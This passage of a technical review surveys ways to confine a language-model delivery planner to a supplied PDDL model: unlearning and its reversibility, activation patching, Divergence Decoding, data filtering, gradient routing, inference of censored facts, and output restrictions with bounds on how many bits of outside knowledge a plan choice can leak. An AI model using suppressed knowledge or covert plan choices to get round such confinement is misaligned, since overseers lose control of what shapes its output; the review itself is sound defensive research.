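Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested whether unlearning erases knowledge by checking whether lost abilities came back. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, unlearn 100 sets of scientific abstracts and computer code in succession. Its accuracy on the forgotten material fell from 78.9% to 9.1%, but a brief recovery procedure raised it to 80.0%. Accuracy on the material the model was meant to retain also fell, from 65.5% to 6.2%, and then recovered to 65.0%, so the unlearning had disabled the model in general and erased very little.

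With a learning rate six times as high, both scores fell to zero and recovered only to about 2%, so the training had probably removed the target knowledge along with everything else. The researchers found one method that seemed to remove the target knowledge permanently and leave a working model. Accuracy on the forgotten material fell from 78.9% to 27.8% and recovered only to 31.5%, while accuracy on retained material ended at 53.5%, twelve points below where it began. They call this result "seemingly irreversible", and the word "seemingly" is justified because their recovery test was milder than in the main experiments.

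Most research on recoverability concerns privacy or misuse, where someone may try to get the knowledge back. A delivery firm has no such opponent. Confinement doesn't require deleting knowledge if suppression keeps it from ever affecting the plan. But many methods suppress only statements of a fact, and a planner can choose a road without stating that River Road floods. A planner that answers "I don't know" to every question about floods may still choose Quarry Road because of them.

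Planning systems can also store knowledge outside the weights, for example in a log of earlier deliveries. The survey describes a medical assistant whose developers removed 100 items from its weights and its stored memory. Searches of the memory then found none of the items, but the assistant still answered 73.0% of questions about them correctly.

### Activation patching as a test of depth

*Activation patching* can show whether a model still contains a fact that it no longer outputs. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, the *hidden state*, to the next. A researcher copies the hidden state from one model into the same layer of another, runs the second model's remaining layers, and checks how its output changes.

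Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, turned this into a score. They used three versions of a model: the full model, which had learned about all of TOFU's invented authors; a retrained model, which had never seen the authors in the forget set; and the unlearned model under test. For each question about a forgotten author, they measured how much probability the full model gave to the correct answer. They then repeated the measurement with hidden states copied in from the other models:

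1. They copied the retrained model's hidden state into layer l of the full model and recorded the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer, Aₗ. A large drop means that the full model holds knowledge at that layer which the retrained model lacks.
2. They did the same with the unlearned model's hidden state and recorded the drop Bₗ. If unlearning erased the knowledge, Bₗ should be about as large as Aₗ. If the knowledge is still there, the full model can read it from the copied state, and Bₗ is close to zero.

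The score averages the ratio of the two drops over the layers where Aₗ exceeds 0.05, giving more weight to layers that hold more of the knowledge:

score = Σₗ Aₗ · min(1, max(0, Bₗ/Aₗ)) / Σₗ Aₗ

A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means the unlearned model has no more of it than the retrained one. In one example, the researchers had trained the model to say it did not know instead of giving the correct answer, "historical fiction". At layer 13, A was 1.299 and B was 0.299, so unlearning had removed only 23% of the knowledge. The score over all layers was 0.209. A simpler test, which translates each hidden state directly into words, gave 0.801 and would have suggested that most of the knowledge had gone. Lee and colleagues think unlearning had changed the form of the hidden state enough that the simpler test missed the knowledge, although the full model's later layers could still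 decode that state.

To check the score, they applied it to 30 models trained with the forget set and 30 trained without it. Given a random model from each group, the score ranks the two correctly 97.1% of the time. A threshold of 0.77 separated the groups best. They then scored 150 unlearned models made with eight methods. The best version of each method, as judged by other measures, scored between 0.251 and 0.871, with NPO at 0.619. Only two methods scored above 0.77, and one of those did very badly on a separate test of whether an outsider could tell that the model had once seen the forget set.

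Training a model to reply "I don't know" produced the lowest scores. One such model scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions, but below 0.05 on each of names, book titles and biographical details. It had learned a new reply while keeping almost all of the knowledge.

This is strong evidence that knowledge often survives unlearning, but it doesn't settle whether a planner would use what survives. The test shows that the *full* model can recover a fact from the unlearned model's hidden state, but the unlearned model's own later layers might not use that fact when it chooses a road. The test also needs a retrained model for comparison. Lee and colleagues had one because the authors in their data were invented and their main model had only a billion weights, but nobody will retrain a frontier model without River Road. They found that the second step alone ranks models almost the same way as the whole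 test, so a firm could still learn which of two methods removes more. Without a fixed scale, though, it couldn't tell whether either had removed enough.

### Divergence Decoding

Another approach leaves the weights alone and corrects the model's output as it writes. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, adjust the logits of a large model using two small ones. In their TOFU experiments, one small model has learned both the forget set and the retain set, and the other only the retain set. The difference between them estimates how the forget set changes a model's predictions, and the method subtracts that effect from the large model:

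ℓ_new = ℓ_large + α (ℓ_without − ℓ_with)

Each ℓ is a model's list of logits, and α sets the strength of the correction. The correction multiplies the large model's probability for each token by (P_without / P_with)^α, then rescales the results to sum to one.

Suppose the large model gives Quarry Road a probability of 80% and River Road 20%. The small model trained on the flood reports gives them 75% and 25%, and the other small model gives them 50% each. With α = 1, the corrected probability of Quarry Road is 57%, so some of the preference remains. With α = 1.5 it is 43%, and the planner favours River Road, which floods. An α of about 1.26 would give an even split, but the firm could work that out only if it knew how a planner without knowledge of the flooding would choose.

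Merchant and Levy recognise that the correction can go too far. If people at the time put the chance of a recession at 20%, the model should too, but too strong a correction might push its estimate even lower. They found the best α by comparing their results with those of a retrained model. It was about 1.5 with small models of 1 billion weights and 1.2 with those of 3 billion, so a value found for one setup can't be reused in another.

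On TOFU, the method scored 0.78 on a combined measure of forgetting, privacy and general usefulness, the same as full retraining, while the best earlier methods reached 0.67. A second version, which blocks the tokens on which the small models differ most, scored 0.85. The first version is still better for confinement, because the goal is to match the retrained model and the blocking version suppressed the forget set much more than retraining did. A planner that blocked "quarry-road" outright, for example, would send every van down River Road. The method was less effective at stopping a model from reciting text word for word, but that hardly matters for a planner.

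An earlier paper, Merchant and Levy's *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025), comes closer to the delivery problem because it tests whether a forbidden fact affects a recommendation. The researchers asked a 27-billion-weight model which companies a given firm might consider buying in the coming year, when the model already contained information about the actual purchase. The correction significantly reduced how often the model named the real target. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge barely changed, going from 77.9% to 77.6%, or 75.1% with blocking. However, the experiment covered only 41 deals, chosen because information about them was mostly missing from the small model. If the "ignorant" small model already contains a fact, the two small models differ less and the correction is weaker.

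### A new correction for every task

Divergence Decoding suits changing tasks better than methods that alter the weights. The firm could train two small models on text about one town, use them for that town's deliveries, and then discard them. The large model's weights would not change, so damage would not build up. The small models increase computation by roughly their combined size divided by the large model's size, or 20% for two 1-billion-weight models beside a 10-billion-weight planner. Merchant and Levy recommend the method for jobs with little output, and a delivery plan is only a few lines long.

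The firm would need access to the planner's logits, which many commercial models don't provide. It would also need small models that format their plans as the large one does. Merchant and Levy warn that if the small models predict a different layout, the correction can become noise at exactly the token that matters. This should be easier to avoid in a strict language like PDDL than in ordinary prose.

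This method still requires a list, because the correction covers only what one small model has learned and the other hasn't. Someone has to find the texts about the floods and the inspections. One could try to cover all outside knowledge at once by comparing an ordinary small model with one trained only on artificial planning problems, but the difference between them would include much of the English language. It would also miss every fact that the large planner knows and the ordinary small model doesn't, and these are likely to include obscure facts about local roads.

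Yoon and colleagues classify such methods as external filters because the knowledge stays in the weights. This matters if the law requires a developer to delete someone's data, but it matters less for confinement, which Lampson treated as a constraint on a running program and which depends only on the program's output.

### Damage to what the planner should keep

Unlearning tends to damage knowledge beyond its target. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, made 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, on ten subjects, and had models unlearn each set separately from the same starting point. With gradient ascent and no retain set, a Llama model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forgotten passages, 3.6 points on other passages about the same subject, and 2.9 points on unrelated subjects. NPO and another gentler method did far less damage to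 other knowledge but also removed far less of the target knowledge, as measured by how well the models predicted the passages.

*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) likewise found that the retained material closest to the forget set suffers most. For a delivery planner made to forget a flood on River Road, that material is presumably general knowledge of roads and routes.

Some of this damage, such as the loss of facts about unrelated subjects, would make a chatbot worse but wouldn't matter to a confined planner, which takes all its facts from M. The planner would get worse if it lost skills such as reading PDDL and keeping track of where the van is. Su and colleagues tested factual knowledge, so their results don't show how much planning ability would survive.

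### Where unlearning could still help

Unlearning looks more promising when the target is one subject that stays the same across tasks. A developer might want a general planner to know as little as possible about making dangerous pathogens, whatever file a customer supplies. The developer can draw up the forget set once, and partial success still has some value. The survey reports that a recent method cut a model's average accuracy on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity to 35.1%, where guessing would score 25%, while the model kept at least 95% of its score on a general test. Someone must still decide what the subject includes. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model made to unlearn bomb-making should lose only the step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry as well.

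The survey also describes removing a skill with ToolDelete, which makes a model forget how to use particular software tools. After it removed a fifth of the tools, performance on tasks that needed the removed tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7, while performance with the remaining tools stayed at about 73. In a system with a supplied model, though, the firm can rule out a tool more simply by leaving the action out of M, because the validator will then reject any plan that uses it.

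Unlearning a subject is therefore most useful when the danger comes from combining permitted actions. Suppose M describes a warehouse and allows any two containers to stand side by side. A planner that knows chemistry could choose, from many valid plans, one that puts two reactive substances together. A planner without that knowledge couldn't do so on purpose but might do so by accident, so the firm would still have to add a rule about those substances to M. Unlearned knowledge is often recoverable, so unlearning protects much better against a planner that might use the knowledge in ordinary work than against a person who has access to the weights and wants to recover it. Developers who control the original training can instead leave the subject out of it.

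## Leaving outside knowledge out of training

A planner can't bring in an outside fact that it never learned and can't work out. Developers who train a model from the start can leave out one subject, most specific facts, or all text except formal planning tasks. Leaving out more reduces the outside knowledge the planner can bring in, but also reduces what it can do beyond the tasks it was trained for.

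### Filtering a subject out of the text

*Data filtering* removes documents about a subject before training begins. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested it on models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They removed biology text that might help someone make a biological weapon.

Their filter has two stages. The first passes any document that contains fewer than two key terms from a list that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then selects which of the rest to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the first stage caught, which was 8.4% of the main training documents.

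The standard multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, when guessing should score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and used a second test that didn't show the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. The filtering also held up under further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject, whereas several hundred steps of such training, or fewer, usually undo safeguards added after pretraining.

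The filtered models could still use the missing facts when given them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. A planner confined to a supplied model needs this ability, though it is a weakness if the aim is to prevent misuse, because a search tool could supply the facts. The study also tested circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject, and found that it stopped models from using the supplied abstracts. A planner treated that way might be unable to use part of its supplied model.

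Filtering, like unlearning, needs a list of what to remove, and the list is never exact. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. A developer can accept losing that many harmless documents to filter out one dangerous subject, but it would be harder to accept when filtering out every fact about every town.

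Other researchers had already found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact. If they are right, a developer could filter out knowledge of the floods on River Road more easily than a habit of trying inland roads first.

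Adding false information didn't help. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the biology documents with errors, then mixed the results into the last phase of training. The models did at least as well on the hazardous questions as after filtering alone, and often better. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the test. So a developer shouldn't count on invented reports of a dry River Road to counteract what a filter missed.

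Later results make filtering look more fragile. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to about a billion weights after removing the most medical documents, which held 20% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The largest filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Filtering individual words instead of whole documents raised this to 230,000. Their own method keeps the document filter and adds a step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents after every 50 steps of ordinary training. This raised the figure to 2.1 million, still about 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining.

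The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to. Predicting the text of a medical paper depends partly on its style and on general biology, which a filtered model can learn quickly, while O'Brien and colleagues tested particular facts. A delivery firm also has no attacker to worry about. But it might fine-tune the planner on its own records, and a few months of drivers' notes could easily contain enough about River Road to undo the filtering.

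Glarou and Jaggi's method has its own drawback for confinement. Filtering raised the largest model's loss on medical questions by 1.27 compared with no filtering, and adding gradient ascent raised it by 4.09. Gradient ascent may have removed some medical knowledge that the filter missed, but part of the difference may also come from active avoidance of correct answers, which would be leakage too.

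### Steering a subject into removable weights

Filtering fails when it misses a document, because the model then learns from that document in the ordinary way. *Gradient routing* keeps all the text but controls where in the network the model stores what it learns. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, did this by changing how training passes error signals back through the network. Write D(v) for the signal that reaches a part v of the network, and u for each part that v feeds into. Then

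D(v) = Σᵤ α(v, u) · D(u) · ∂u/∂v

The last factor is how strongly u responds to a change in v. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training. If the developer sets some α's to 0 for a given text, the signal can't pass along those connections, so the text doesn't change the weights behind them. To remove a subject, Cloud and colleagues add extra neurons to the model, route the subject's text to them during training, and delete them afterwards.

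The method can catch unlabelled text. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single internal dimension of a model. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". They call this *absorption*. Once some neurons have learned features for a subject, the model also uses those features on related text, so it is less likely to learn them again elsewhere. In a test of making a model forget children's stories about forests, routing removed more than filtering did whenever some of the forest stories were unlabelled, but it also made the model worse at the other stories.

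Absorption is attractive for confinement because nobody can label every text that bears on River Road. But the developer doesn't choose what gets absorbed. Oregon was absorbed along with California, and general knowledge of roads might be absorbed along with the floods.

Shilov and colleagues developed a version called *selective gradient masking*, which blocks changes to the weights directly instead of blocking signals inside the network. They divide the weights into a small removable set, θ_remove, and the rest, θ_keep. In the simplest form of training, with a step size η and a loss L, a text labelled as belonging to the subject changes the weights like this:

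θ_remove ← θ_remove − η ∂L/∂θ_remove

θ_keep ← θ_keep

For text confidently labelled as being about something else, the method sets the removable weights, θ_remove, to zero while the model makes its predictions, so that the model learns to predict without them. The method trains all the weights as usual on text with no clear label. When training ends, it sets θ_remove to zero permanently.

They tested this on a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. They compared it with a weak filter that removed biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general ability, the masked model had less knowledge of biology than either filtered model. It also kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model did. Masking took 5% or 6% more computation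 to reach the same general ability. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens after either masking or strict filtering, compared with 13 million after a standard unlearning method.

A second experiment measured how much missed labels matter. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish, leaving a fifth of it unlabelled. The training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after the deletion the model's Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000. With a filter, all 144 million would have had their full effect. The share of unlabelled Spanish that effectively contributed to learning fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. These are tiny models, though, and Spanish is much easier to tell from English than facts about one road are from facts about roads in general.

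A single training run also yields two models, one with knowledge of the subject and one without. A developer could give both the same delivery file and check whether their routes differ. This is a rough version of the comparison between worlds in the definition of confinement.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, want to make every source of training text removable, so that a developer could choose later which to switch off. This would suit a firm whose next delivery is in a different town. They explain that giving each source its own set of weights won't work, because there can be millions of sources and a model whose sources share no weights can't learn abilities that span them. Planning is presumably one of those abilities. A practical design therefore needs some shared weights, which could also hold outside knowledge.

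### Omitted facts that a model can infer

Even a perfect filter removes only what the text states explicitly. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tests whether a model can piece together a censored fact from hints scattered across its training text.

In their best-known experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about the distance and direction between known cities and five places (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) identified only by labels such as "City 50337". Each place had about 5,000 statements, all involving cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added noise so that the model couldn't match distances it had memorised. The model could still say that City 50337 was Paris and answer questions about its country and typical food, without writing out any reasoning. Across ten fine-tuned models, the answers were consistently better than a baseline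 built from the same kind of question about randomly chosen places.

GPT-3.5 apparently worked out the city during training. It essentially failed when Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt and allowed no written reasoning, so it didn't get the answer by rereading them when asked.

In much the same way, a model could infer that River Road floods. Even if a filter removed every report of a flood there, the remaining text might still mention high insurance premiums on the street, buses that take another route each February, and a hardware shop that sells a lot of sandbags. A filter looking for floods would pass all of these documents, because no single one says that the road floods.

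There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. GPT-3.5's training data already covered Paris extensively, so the model had to link a new label to existing information, which is easier than reconstructing a fact that no text contains. It also had 5,000 measurements to work from, and few real secrets would leave that much evidence. Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models learning complicated structures, and left open how much it mattered for the models of the time. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they compared, and today's models are far stronger than either.

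Later experiments have found related effects using variations on the Paris test. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that were fine-tuned to make risky choices and could then report that they were risky. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models learn more from sources that the rest of their training data shows to be reliable. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds, and it began to act as if it lived in the nineteenth century. A developer who filters text therefore has to consider what the remaining text implies as well as what it states.

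This seems at first to conflict with the results from O'Brien and colleagues, whose models showed almost no knowledge of the filtered subject. The breadth of their filter is probably part of the explanation, since it removed a lot of harmless biology and must have removed many of the hints too. Their models were also small. A larger model would probably need an even broader filter, which would remove more useful knowledge. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering out medicine raised the loss on biology questions by 0.44, compared with 0.03 for general questions.

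### Separating facts from skills

A developer could try to keep any specific facts out of the weights, rather than choosing subjects to leave out. The model would learn language and reasoning, and look up facts in a separate store. To confine the planner, the developer would disconnect the store and supply M.

Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, built models of this kind with up to 360 million weights. They first had other models mark the facts in the training text, such as a date or a person's birthplace. During training, the model learns to predict all the text except the marked facts:

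L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over every token xₜ outside a marked fact

It also learns when to request a fact and, through a second loss term omitted here, how to find the right one. In use, the model produces a marker where it needs a fact, the system inserts the closest match from the store, and the model continues writing. The largest store held 2.2 billion entries.

Feldman and colleagues then blocked the model from using the store, which is the test that matters for confinement. The table compares the model with an ordinary one of the same size trained on the same text. Scores are percentages.

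| Test | Ordinary model | With the store | Store blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA (obscure people and things) | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| T-REx (completing factual statements) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| FactScore (accuracy of short biographies) | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

The researchers conclude that the facts have moved out of the weights. The drop from the second column to the third supports this, but the comparison with the ordinary model supports it less well. With the store blocked, the model still completed a third of the factual statements, did almost as well as the ordinary model on obscure people and things, and wrote more accurate biographies than the ordinary model. Some of this is surely guesswork, since a person's name often suggests their nationality.

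The model probably still learns some outside knowledge, because the loss skips only the marked words and the words around them carry information too. In the sentence "River Road closed after flooding, so drivers used Quarry Road", the annotators might mark "flooding" and leave the rest for the model to learn. General statements are a bigger problem, because annotators are less likely to mark common sense such as "low-lying roads flood".

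Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple chose to leave such general knowledge in the core. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2026) combines a small "anchor" model with a large bank of extra weights, divided into blocks by topic. For each question, the system attaches the few blocks that match the topic. The anchor is meant to hold common knowledge and reasoning, and the bank is meant to hold rare facts.

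Their results give little sign that the anchor contains less knowledge than an ordinary model. A 410-million-weight anchor scored 45.9% on a set of knowledge-heavy tests with the matching blocks attached, and 41.8% with a general-purpose block in their place. An ordinary model of that size, trained on as much text, scored 41.1%. Rare facts may still be separated from the anchor in a way the averages don't show. When the researchers blocked the best-matching sixteenth of the bank, the same model's accuracy on the atomic numbers of the elements fell from 70% to 20%. Floods on one road are also a rare fact, so the method might suit the delivery firm better than the test averages suggest, although the anchor would still contain the knowledge that riverside roads tend to flood.

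Training on much less text doesn't produce an ignorant model either. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a billion weights on only 40 billion different tokens, for about $1,500. The training data was pairs of instructions and responses instead of ordinary web pages, and the model processes its input repeatedly before it answers. It scored 84.5% on school mathematics problems and 56.2% on harder ones. Wang and colleagues see this as a step towards a compact reasoning core with its facts stored elsewhere, but they haven't built the separate store of facts.

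The core itself contains outside knowledge. It scored 60.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from law to virology, slightly more than a Llama model with three times as many weights and about 150 times as much training. Its training text came from a collection that included 21.7 billion tokens of rewritten Wikipedia, so the score is not surprising. The model's predecessor solved only symbolic puzzles. Teaching the design to handle language meant training it on text, most of which is about the world.

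### Planners trained only on formal tasks

A planner that reads PDDL doesn't need to understand ordinary language, so developers can train a network from scratch on random tasks generated by a program and solved by a classical planner. The program would produce the same data whether or not River Road had ever flooded. The weights therefore contain no information about such facts (I(θ; W | M, g) = 0), and by the data-processing inequality the plans can't contain any either. This is the only method so far that keeps a trained network and guarantees confinement without a list of what to exclude.

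The guarantee holds only if both the training tasks and their solutions are artificial. If the firm trains the network on its own past deliveries, and its dispatchers avoided River Road every winter, the network will learn to avoid it too.

Several groups have trained planners on formal tasks, usually for speed or to see what networks can learn. In *Learning General Policies for Planning through GPT Models*, Rossetti, Tummolo and colleagues (2024) took the kind of network used in chatbots and trained it from scratch on solved planning problems. Their system, PlanGPT, writes a plan for each new problem. Each domain needs its own trained model.

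In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained a network to imitate the steps of an A\* search as well as the final plan, and then trained it further on shorter versions of those searches. The resulting network, Searchformer, optimally solved 93.7% of new Sokoban puzzles, with up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A\* program it had learned from. It too learned the rules of its puzzles from examples, so it would have to be retrained if the rules changed.

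Graph networks come closer to working from the supplied model. They represent a task as a set of objects joined by relations, and a single trained network can handle any number of objects. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks*, trained such networks to choose actions, again one domain at a time. Such a network can ignore the objects' names, so it would need a separate rule to choose between River Road and Quarry Road. These networks also cannot distinguish some relationships among three or more objects.

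*Learning Domain-Independent Planning Heuristics with Hypergraph Networks* (Shen, Trevizan and Thiébaux, 2020) went further with a network that estimates a task's remaining cost for a conventional search. The estimates were useful even in domains the network hadn't seen in training. The search reads the rules from M, so the firm could change its loading rules without retraining anything.

Pretrained planners are much more general than most of these systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled all eight of Corrêa and colleagues' domains by reading the PDDL, without separate training for each. The scores aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ in size. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only a third of its Sokoban tasks, but this doesn't show that Searchformer is better at Sokoban.

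A firm that wants confinement could use a classical planner instead of a network trained only on formal tasks. The best classical planner in the same experiment did almost as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. It works in any domain written in the right form of PDDL, needs no training, and has no outside knowledge to remove. The network is worth training only if it improves on that planner, most plausibly by being faster on one kind of task that the firm solves thousands of times a day.

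## Limiting what the language model sees and what it can return

A firm can leave outside knowledge in the language model and restrict how the model affects the plan. This works as long as nothing the model returns can bring that knowledge into the plan. Many planning systems already restrict language models in similar ways, though mostly to get correct plans or faster searches. The table lists four designs, starting with the least restrictive.

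| Design | What the language model reads | What it returns | What it can still affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing plans to a validator | The whole supplied model, plus error reports | A complete plan | Which valid plan the customer gets |
| Choosing among permitted actions | The current situation, the goal and a list of actions | One action at a time | Which valid plan the customer gets, and whether there is one |
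| Writing a heuristic for a greedy search | The domain and a few sample tasks | A program | Which valid plan the search finds first |
| Ordering a search for one fixed plan | Anything | An order in which to search | Whether the plan arrives, and when |

### Proposing whole plans

In the loosest design, called LLM-Modulo, the language model reads the whole file, including the names, and writes a complete plan. A validator checks the plan. If a step breaks a rule, the system reports the error to the language model, which tries again until a plan passes or the attempts run out.

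The loop can make up for weak planning, but it does little to confine the language model to the supplied model. The validator's reports contain only facts about the supplied model and the plan, so they add no outside knowledge, but they don't remove what the language model already has. If the language model picks Quarry Road because of the lax inspections and its first plan is valid, the loop ends and the customer gets that plan.

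The firm could add stricter checks, such as rejecting any plan with a total distance over 10. Every check that rejects some valid plans leaves the language model fewer to choose from, and the number left limits leakage.

### How much a choice of plan can carry

Suppose M and g are fixed and the system could return any of N plans. Then

I(π; W | M, g) ≤ H(π | M, g) ≤ log₂ N

A plan can't reveal more information than the uncertainty about which plan the planner will return, and that uncertainty is greatest when all N plans are equally likely. With eight equally good plans, the planner can leak at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which is enough to show which of eight roads has the laxest inspections. A longer task with ten such independent choices has 8¹⁰ = 2³⁰ plans, or about a billion, so the limit is 30 bits, enough to spell a six-letter word at five bits per letter.

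These figures are upper limits, and actual leakage may be far lower. A planner that uses outside knowledge only to avoid roads that flood takes up a small part of the capacity.

A plan can also carry more information than the number of routes suggests. A basic validator would accept a plan that loads and unloads the parcel a few extra times before the van leaves. With zero to seven extra rounds and two roads, there are 16 possible plans, which can carry 4 bits. If the van must load eight parcels and their order doesn't matter, it can load them in 40,320 ways, which can carry about 15 bits. A conventional program can remove this extra capacity with little computation by deleting pointless steps and sorting the loading steps alphabetically, but the choice of road remains.

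### Choosing among permitted actions

In a tighter design, a conventional program lists the actions the rules allow at each step, the language model picks one, and the program applies it. Once the parcel is in the van at the depot, the list has three entries: drive to River Road, drive to Quarry Road, or unload the parcel. The model's choice can therefore convey at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information.

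The list prevents illegal steps, but over a whole task the model can still choose any plan the rules allow. It has less influence on the plan if the system consults it less often. In *Inspire or Predict?*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe a system that works out an order for the goals, splits the task into subtasks and passes them to a classical planner. The system consults the language model only when the planner runs out of time on a subtask. If that happened three times in a task, and the model chose one of eight actions each time, its choices could carry at most 9 bits of information.

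Yu and colleagues compared two ways of using the model at that point. In *LLM4Inspire* it uses general knowledge to choose among the permitted actions. In *LLM4Predict* it uses knowledge of the domain to predict an intermediate situation, which the planner then tries to reach. LLM4Predict did better, and the researchers conclude that common sense can't replace the constraints of the domain. This is mildly encouraging for confinement, because a confined planner would have to give up guidance from general knowledge, which was the less useful kind. But a predicted situation can carry more information than a choice from a short list. One that specifies 20 true-or-false facts can carry up to 20 bits.

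How a system describes the choices also matters. In *Automating the Generation of Prompts for LLM-based Action Choice in PDDL Planning*, Stein, Fišer and colleagues (2025) used a language model to translate PDDL into ordinary-language prompts for choosing actions. These prompts worked better than the PDDL itself. Overall, choosing actions this way performed far worse than classical planners, although in some domains the best configuration handled larger tasks than A\* did with a standard admissible heuristic. The translation probably weakens confinement, because a sentence about driving a van along River Road gives the language model more to connect with its training than a line of PDDL does, and the translator can add details of its own.

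### Writing a heuristic for a search

A language model can also write a program before the task arrives, for a classical search to use later. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, asked language models to write Python heuristics for one domain at a time. The prompt contained the domain file, the smallest and largest of a set of training tasks, and example heuristics for two other domains. They requested 25 programs per domain, tried each on the training tasks, and kept the one that solved the most.

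They tested the chosen programs on 720 tasks in eight domains. With heuristics written by DeepSeek-R1, the search solved 373 tasks. The same search software solved 243 with a standard heuristic, and a faster planner written in C++ solved 295. DeepSeek-R1 solved only 174 when it wrote the plans itself. Language models have since become much better at writing plans directly, so a firm no longer needs this design just to get good plans. The design is still attractive for confinement because, as with LeanPlan, no language model takes part once the firm submits its task.

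The search in these experiments was *greedy best-first search*. Of the situations it has reached but not yet explored, it always explores the one with the lowest estimated remaining cost. Unlike A\*, it ignores the cost so far, and it stops at the first plan it finds. The heuristic therefore affects which plan it returns, including whether that plan is one of the shortest. Suppose the route by Quarry Road were 14 instead of 10. A\* with an admissible heuristic would return the River Road plan. A greedy search that estimated 5 from River Road and 4 from Quarry Road would explore Quarry Road first and, if its later estimates on that route stayed below 5, would return the longer plan.

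### Why a sound search doesn't give confinement

A search is *sound* if every plan it returns is valid. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) prove that several ways of using programs written by language models are sound. In the simplest, the program is a policy that reads the situation and the list of permitted actions and returns one of them. If a bug makes it return anything else, the surrounding code picks a permitted action at random. Every returned plan is valid because each action is permitted when the system takes it, and the system returns a sequence only if it reaches the goal.

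This argument does not depend on why the program chooses one permitted action over another, so a policy that takes Quarry Road because of the inspections is also sound. Greedy search is likewise sound with any heuristic, even a useless one, because its soundness comes from the code that applies the rules and checks the goal.

Using a fixed program also limits leakage through the program's size. A program of 4,000 characters, at eight bits per character, can hold at most 32,000 bits. If the rest of the planner is deterministic and uses no outside knowledge, all the plans it makes with that program can together contain no more than 32,000 bits of information from the language model. A language model that writes each plan afresh can draw on billions of weights every time. Most of a heuristic's code also has to handle the domain's rules, which leaves little room for facts about roads, although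 a single preference for Quarry Road takes very little code.

An auditor can also read the program. A line that mentions Quarry Road by name would be easy to spot, but a preference might also come from something less obvious, such as the order in which the code goes through the roads. The firm can prevent the heuristic from using names by replacing them with numbers before passing the objects to it, so that a line about "quarry-road" matches nothing. The firm would still have to look for rules that work without names, such as a small penalty for low roads.

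### Checking programs against a property

The same three researchers later found a more efficient way to get good heuristics, which also gives the heuristic more control over the plan. Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, asked for heuristics that are *direct*. A heuristic is direct if a planner that starts from the initial situation and only takes steps that lower the estimate always has another such step available until it reaches the goal. A planner with a direct heuristic doesn't need to search. It can use *hill climbing*, which repeatedly takes any step that lowers the estimate until it reaches the goal.

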